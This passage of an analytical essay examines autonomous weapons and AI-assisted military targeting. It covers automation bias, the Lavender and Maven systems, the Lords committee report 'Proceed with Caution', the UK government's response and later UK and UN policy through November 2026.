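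People can also misunderstand what the machine is doing. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, gave the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee an example in June 2023. Two navy pilots on a training exercise agree that one will fire a dummy missile at the other. The pilot who is firing selects the right tube and fires. A simple automatic system detects that something is blocking the tube and switches to another, which holds a live missile. The switch would help in combat, but the system has no information that this is an exercise, and the pilot does not know that the system will switch tubes.

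Schwarz is right that operators rarely know how developers trained a system. But commanders have always relied on people whose training they cannot inspect, such as informants and intelligence analysts. They need some evidence of how reliable a source is, and the West Point cadets used such evidence. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser, human or AI, had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The civilians made almost no distinction between the two cases.

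A commander can also ask an analyst how he reached a conclusion, and designers try to make this possible with machines by having them explain their recommendations. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between trust in the system and trust in human officers. The extra trust is an improvement only if the recommendations deserve it, and a persuasive explanation of a bad one would make matters worse. The published summaries report how willing people were to approve strikes, but not whether they approved the right ones.

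Numbers can be persuasive in the same way. Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge, told the Lords that she had tested an algorithm that mistook a cat for a dog. When a peer said he had recently mistaken a dog for a cat himself, she replied, "You didn't shoot it." Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told* reports that she feared that after a wrongful strike, people would cite the weapon's calculations as proof that the target was military.

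### Twenty seconds per target

In the Lords debate of April 2024, the Bishop of Newcastle spoke of a database that had identified 37,000 potential targets in Gaza. Baroness Hodgson of Abinger, a member of the committee, said that users of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, reportedly gave each target 20 seconds' consideration (Hansard). If both figures are right and people reviewed every name, the whole review took about 206 hours, or about 26 eight-hour days for one person.

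In twenty seconds, an analyst can read a name and glance at a summary, but cannot check either. The machine did not require this pace, however. Spending ten minutes on each name would have taken about 6,170 hours, which 20 analysts working 12-hour days could have completed in the same 26 days. That is a small team for an army at war. Some targets move and cannot wait, but a shortage of time across a whole list results largely from staffing decisions.

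The 20-second figure is disputed. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they say Lavender's use instead reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders were prepared to accept. Even then, if commanders accepted a threshold at which 5% of names were mistaken, a list of 37,000 would contain 1,850 people who should not have been on it. But the commanders who set such a threshold would have made a moral decision and could be held to account for it. Judgement would have moved up the chain of command, leaving the person who approved each name with much less to decide.

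### Maven and the Minab school

The American equivalent is Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sources and helps staff to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an army corps using it needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran that began in February 2026, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

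If staff can assemble a target file in ten minutes instead of five hours, the commander could use some of the saved time to think about the target. Schwarz expects armies to use it for more strikes instead, and the number of targets in Iran suggests she is right. Cutting 2,000 people to 20 also removes many who might have noticed that something was wrong.

One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (*Newsweek*, November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault ("Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery", *Outlook India*, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

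The three reported causes would support Schwarz's argument to different degrees. Outdated intelligence can mislead planners who use no AI at all. If people ignored warnings, then somebody had seen the danger, and the failure of human judgement was that others didn't listen. Of the three, only overreliance on AI is the deference she describes, and without official findings nobody outside the investigation can tell how much it contributed.

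### Training, design and limits on use

Jurriaan van Diggelen, who leads Dutch research on human-machine teams, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in May 2023 that designers can reduce over-reliance. A system can warn its user when it is uncertain or when it encounters something absent from its training data. Over time, the user learns when to trust it and when to step in. This would help the officer with the warehouse if the system could detect that the washing was unusual.

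Van Diggelen's answer to the problem of speed was "prior control", in which people decide in advance, while they have time, what the machine should do in each situation they can foresee. A commander might allow a weapon to attack only tanks, inside one valley, for the next half hour, and program it to stop if it detects civilian vehicles. She would be exercising moral judgement even without seeing each target. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, was doubtful because witnesses had told the committee that an algorithm may behave differently in seemingly identical circumstances. Prior control also cannot cover a situation that nobody foresaw.

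Nolan agreed that limits on time, area and type of target were extremely important. She was less hopeful about training people out of automation bias, and called eliminating it "probably a pipe dream". The week before, she had put a bug into her own code by accepting a bad change from ChatGPT's review. She said people are very poor supervisors of machines that are usually right, because the work is so boring. Her remedy was to give them an active part in the task. One way would be to make officers record their own assessment before they see the machine's, as in the experiments.

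Officers also need a reason to disagree with the system. The Modern War Institute points out in *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* that a commander who wrongly overrules the system may look reckless, while one who follows it can say she used the best tool available. Training on automation bias will not change this incentive if armies punish commanders for wrongly overruling the system but excuse them for wrongly following it.

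Lord Houghton, the former armed forces chief, wanted the committee to find a way forward instead of more complications. He proposed that Britain proceed cautiously, never fielding a weapon whose behaviour people cannot understand or forecast, and keeping every weapon it does field under meaningful human control. He thought commanders could safely delegate more as the technology improved, starting from defensive guns like Phalanx. Nolan warned against drawing too many lessons from those guns, because their operators are usually beside them and can look out of the window, whereas the person who launches a roaming weapon may be far from anything it attacks.

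## How the committee and the government responded

The committee published its report, "Proceed with Caution", on 1 December 2023. It contained 36 conclusions and recommendations, according to the UK government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*. In *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), UK Parliament's summary of the report, the committee called human control over these weapons essential "both to ensure human moral agency and legal compliance". Schwarz also valued human control, but she doubted that anyone could secure it, while the committee thought the Ministry of Defence could do so with enough effort.

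The committee did not necessarily get the idea from her. Enemark also argued from moral agency, and used the phrase in his evidence.

The government replied in February 2024. Officials reprinted the committee's conclusions above their answers in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). On five issues, the positions were as follows:

| Issue | Schwarz, April 2023 | Committee, December 2023 | Government, February 2024 |
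|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AWS | Wanted a precise one and liked the ICRC's | Wanted one "without further delay" | Refused |
| Human control | Saw "clear limits" to it | Wanted it at every stage, above all in selecting and attacking targets | Agreed, as existing policy |
| Training | Doubted that users could know enough about a changing system | Wanted operators to know enough to override the system | Agreed, but said operators need less technical knowledge than engineers |
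| Accountability | Found it "extremely fuzzy" who would be responsible | Said that accountability cannot pass to machines | Agreed |
| International rules | Wanted international consensus on a definition | Wanted a swift agreement centred on human moral agency | Said that existing IHL is enough |

The committee also shared several of Schwarz's practical concerns, including escalation and the risk that armed groups would build autonomous weapon systems from commercial drones and open-source software. It accepted that real-world training data is scarce and that a supplier may not let anyone inspect the data behind its model. Schwarz had concluded that nobody could train such a weapon properly, but the committee asked for better data, continuous audits and independent certification.

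### The definition that Britain refused

The committee proposed two definitions. A "fully" autonomous weapon system could, once activated, identify, select and attack targets with lethal force without further help from an operator. A "partially" autonomous one would have some decision-making autonomy in critical functions, including identification and classification. The first definition is close to the ICRC's wording. The second is much wider and might cover software that only finds targets for people to attack, so it fits Schwarz's concerns better than the definition she chose.

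During the inquiry, the ministry said that an overly narrow definition could soon become outdated. After the committee proposed flexible definitions, the government's main objection became political. It said that people in the debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, and that this threatened British defence at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine. But the United States has had a broad definition since 2012, as Enemark told the committee, and has not accepted a ban.

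Lord Browne, a member of the committee, complained in the Lords debate of 19 April 2024 that regulating AWS without a definition was like making a suit for a man whose measurements were secret (Hansard (2024)). The lack of a definition also helps ministers. The Earl of Minto, the defence minister who replied to the debate, said that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. That would have been hard to say under the committee's definition, which would cover a Phalanx gun in automatic mode.

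The government also made a better objection, that the committee's definitions depend on what a system could do and so might cover a weapon whose autonomous mode the armed forces never allow it to use. How much this matters depends on how easily someone could enable that mode. Enemark warned that if an operator can hand control to the machine by flicking a switch, people will be tempted to do so. A weapon that engineers would first have to rebuild is much less worrying, but the committee's wording does not distinguish between the two.

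### Can anyone secure human control?

The committee admitted that human control is hard to define. How much control is enough depends on how complex and transparent the system is, how well its operators are trained, and where, when and for how long they use it. The committee still wanted the ministry to work out a minimum level of control.

The government answered that it was already committed to meaningful human control through context-appropriate human involvement. It said, for example, that a fight at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would. Schwarz could accept much of that, since she rules out AWS on fast-changing battlefields and against people. But unlike her, the government set no fixed limits, saying that human involvement should vary with context without specifying how little would be too little.

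The government's best argument was that many people share control of a weapon with its operator. Before anyone uses the weapon, they test it, train its operators and write the policies that govern it. During an operation, they set its limits and monitor its performance, and afterwards they investigate what happened and update the system. This answers part of Schwarz's point about time, because the people who test a weapon and decide where the armed forces may use it can have months to think.

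The Harpy, a weapon Enemark described, shows what these layers can miss. Made by the Israeli company IAI, it circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then crashes into the radar and explodes. It can't stay up beyond a set time or leave a set area. A careful army could also test it thoroughly and choose an area where it expects no civilians. But if a family walks up to the radar, the Harpy apparently has no way to notice them, and its operators may not be able to call it off. Even if everyone involved used good judgement, the family could be killed without anyone having judged whether to kill them.

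Unlike Schwarz, Enemark offered a way to tell whether human control is meaningful. He suggested five indicators:

- People control the system's critical functions.
- They can intervene in time.
- They do not trust the AI too much.
- Somebody can fairly take the blame for wrongdoing.
- The designers have built human control into the system.

The Harpy fails the first criterion and will often fail the second. Other weapons could pass all five, so an official could use the list to decide which weapons to approve. The government offered no comparable test in its response.

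The government did agree with the committee that accountability cannot pass to a machine. The ministry said it assigns accountability through safety duties, rules of engagement and the chain of command. These arrangements can ensure that someone has to answer for a strike, but they do not address Schwarz's concern that blaming that person may be unfair.

The layers may even make blame harder to place. If twenty people each made one small decision about a weapon, each can reasonably say that the death was not their doing. Still, investigators can find and correct a fault even when nobody deserves punishment, and that may save more lives than settling who was to blame.

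The committee wanted training to give operators the knowledge and confidence to override the system. The government agreed but said an operator is unlikely to need a software engineer's knowledge. That seems right, because an operator mainly needs to know when the system fails, and can learn this without knowing how its code works. The ministry also said it was exploring licences for military AI operators, with regular recertification. This is a sensible plan for a weapon that rarely changes, but if engineers update the weapon frequently, as Schwarz expected, a certificate earned on an earlier version does not show that the operator knows how the current one fails.

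The same difficulty affects legal reviews. The committee asked the government to show Parliament that it could review weapons that keep learning after deployment, and to set thresholds for a new review. The government replied that a new review would be appropriate if an update made "material changes" to the weapon, but it set no threshold. A weapon could change a great deal through many updates that each seemed too small to require a new review.

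### An agreement about moral agency

The committee's most ambitious proposal was a swift international agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems. It wanted states to agree on the requirements a weapon must meet to comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), to make "the retention of human moral agency" central to those requirements, and to prohibit weapons that did not meet them. The government replied that IHL already provides an effective framework for any technology and forbids the behaviour that worried the committee.

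The government's response does not answer the committee's point about moral agency. A weapon might always comply with the law without any person judging whether a particular killing was right. Ron Arkin's proposal to program weapons to follow the laws of war depends on that possibility. If the committee was right to value moral agency as well as legal compliance, a law that secures only compliance is not enough. The government could have argued that international humanitarian law implicitly requires human judgement, as some lawyers do, or that moral agency matters less than the committee thought. It made neither argument and instead wrote about human responsibility and accountability.

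The government also argued that hostile states would use international law to hold back British research while they developed unsafe weapons themselves. Minto told the Lords that a swift agreement would be "a gift to our adversaries". Some members of the committee also had doubts. Lord Hamilton said that he was less keen on the proposal than he perhaps should be, having signed the report, because he was certain that states would never agree to tighten international humanitarian law.

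The Earl of Erroll, who was not on the committee, also worried that Britain would restrict itself while others ignored the rules. His example was the treaty banning cluster munitions, which some major military powers never joined. Yet he said he agreed with it absolutely, because of what the munitions leave behind. A country can therefore have good reason to give up a weapon that its enemies keep. Whether it should do so with AWS depends on how much military advantage it would lose, which neither the government nor Schwarz estimated.

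### Schwarz's reply and the Lords debate

In Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*, Schwarz said she saw some encouraging signs in the government's response but, as an ethicist, found it disappointing. She said "responsibility" had become a thin substitute for engaging with ethics. In her view, the term also let Western governments divide states into responsible ones like themselves and irresponsible ones like Russia and China, which made it easier to dismiss critics. On keeping a person involved, she predicted that "serial acceptances of targets without much scrutiny will be the norm".

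The complaint about the word "responsibility" is fair if Schwarz means institutional responsibility, which the ministry can assign by naming an officer. Taking responsibility in the fuller sense is part of what she means by ethics. Her prediction about approvals, which she called "an obvious trajectory", is less well supported, because experiments with cadets and Israeli personnel suggest that trained people often resist a machine's advice. The pace that commanders demand may matter more, and the government set no minimum time for considering a target.

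Peter Burt of the campaign group Drone Wars wrote in a blog post quoted by Computer Weekly that the government had supported the recommendations that suited its plans and rejected the few that substantially challenged them. The government's rejection of a definition and a swift agreement supports his view. In at least one case, however, the government accepted criticism. It agreed that it had "more to do" after the committee said it did not find the ministry as transparent as it claimed to be. By the time of the debate, it had published the minutes of all six meetings of its AI ethics panel.

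Lord Lisvane, the committee's chairman, opened that debate by giving the response "two cheers". He welcomed the commitments on human control and operator training but regretted the refusal to define AWS. Lord Mitchell, another member, called the reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong".

Lord Houghton said that some witnesses seemed to make a living by turning a practical problem of battlefield management into "an ethical challenge of Gordian complexity". He did not name anyone, but Schwarz's evidence fits the description. Moments later, he said that identifying the need to preserve "the pre-eminence of human agency" was perhaps the most important thing the committee had done.

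Houghton, who declared that he advised three companies with an interest in defence AI, could hold both views consistently. He thought civilised armed forces already regulate killing very well and that people will nearly always decide when a legal or ethical constraint applies. If so, a well-run army has human agency and needs to protect it, which is a practical job. Schwarz objects that working with the machines changes the people who are supposed to protect that agency.

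The Bishop of Newcastle, Helen-Ann Hartley, came closer to Schwarz's view than any other speaker. She warned of "a cultural rewiring or feedback loop" that would corrode the human responsibility on which just war depends. She wanted the armed forces to state their moral values and build them into the weapons, an idea that Schwarz would distrust. She did not conclude that Britain should stop. Minto did not address the bishop's warning. Lord Stevens of Birmingham had more practical concerns and wanted Parliament to tell the Royal Navy to "proceed with speed".

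### British policy since 2024

The government had promised to publish rules in early 2024 on how to put the ministry's five ethical principles into practice. Schwarz told Computer Weekly that she was keen to see them and that there might still be hope. The ministry issued them in November 2024 as JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. Officials had said the document would cover governance, accountabilities, processes and reporting. Rules of that kind can require someone to check a system at each stage and record the result, which the principles alone did not, but they cannot settle whether the person approving a strike has exercised moral judgement.

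The ethics panel had a wider brief, which was to advise on and challenge the ministry's AI policies. The ministry set it up in 2021, with one of its own most senior officials as chair. At its sixth meeting, in September 2023, the panel considered how three research projects had tried to apply the principles. The committee wanted it to examine ethics in armed conflict and in AWS as well. The government replied that the panel's terms of reference already allowed this, and that it was considering whether independent experts could look at sensitive cases. Letting them do so would be an improvement, because the hardest questions are likely to arise in projects that the ministry keeps secret.

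In January 2025, six months after Labour came to power, the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* urged the ministry to adopt AI faster and become more comfortable with taking risks. The MPs reported that some Ukrainian drones were already using AI to identify and attack targets where jamming cut them off from their pilots, as Earl Attlee had expected. They did not examine the ethics of lethal AI, saying the Lords had covered it in detail. But the Lords had appointed their committee only for 2023, and Mitchell had complained that the government ignored his request for a way to keep its findings under review, so the MPs were relying on a finished inquiry into a subject that was changing quickly.

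In June 2025, the government's Strategic Defence Review proposed to make the armed forces "ten times more lethal", partly through a £1 billion "digital targeting web" connecting sensors to weapons. In *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity of the military* (2025), Schwarz argued that such a web could leave soldiers minutes or even seconds to decide whether a target was legitimate. She cited an American think tank's report that Maven could let a small army team make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. For a team of 20, that would be one decision per person every 72 seconds. Many tactical decisions are trivial, but nobody could properly weigh a decision to kill somebody at that rate.

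She also imagined a system that warns commanders of a hostile tank near a border when the vehicle is really a school bus. Better image recognition would make that mistake rarer, but it would not give the commanders more time to check the warning.

Schwarz also noticed a change of tone. In 2022, the ministry had stressed that people must understand AI systems and their decisions. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review said that technology was outpacing regulation and that Britain's competitors were unlikely to share its ethical standards. Schwarz accepted that this might be true but denied that it justified lower standards at home. Her concerns apply to the targeting web even if a person approves every strike. In that case, the ICRC's definition of AWS would not cover the web, though the committee's "partial" definition might have covered it.

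Pressure for international rules continued in a Lords debate on 5 June 2026, when the Conservative peer Baroness Helic asked what the government was doing to build them. She compared the arrival of autonomous weapons to that of nuclear arms, but said autonomous weapons are cheap and harder to contain (UK Defence Journal's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment peer warns* (2026)).

Britain was more flexible in the UN talks than Minto's remark about a gift to adversaries suggests. In March 2023, it co-sponsored draft articles on weapons that could not be used lawfully. Later that year, it joined other states in telling a group of experts to draw up "elements of an instrument" by 2025, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules (The Science Diplomat, "U.N. advances autonomous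 weapons rules without committing to a treaty", November 2026). Britain did not block the agreement, although it could have because the talks proceed by consensus.

According to The Science Diplomat, experts now have two years to draft a text, and governments have left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. Binding or not, the text will have to specify which weapons it covers, so Britain will find it hard to keep avoiding a definition.
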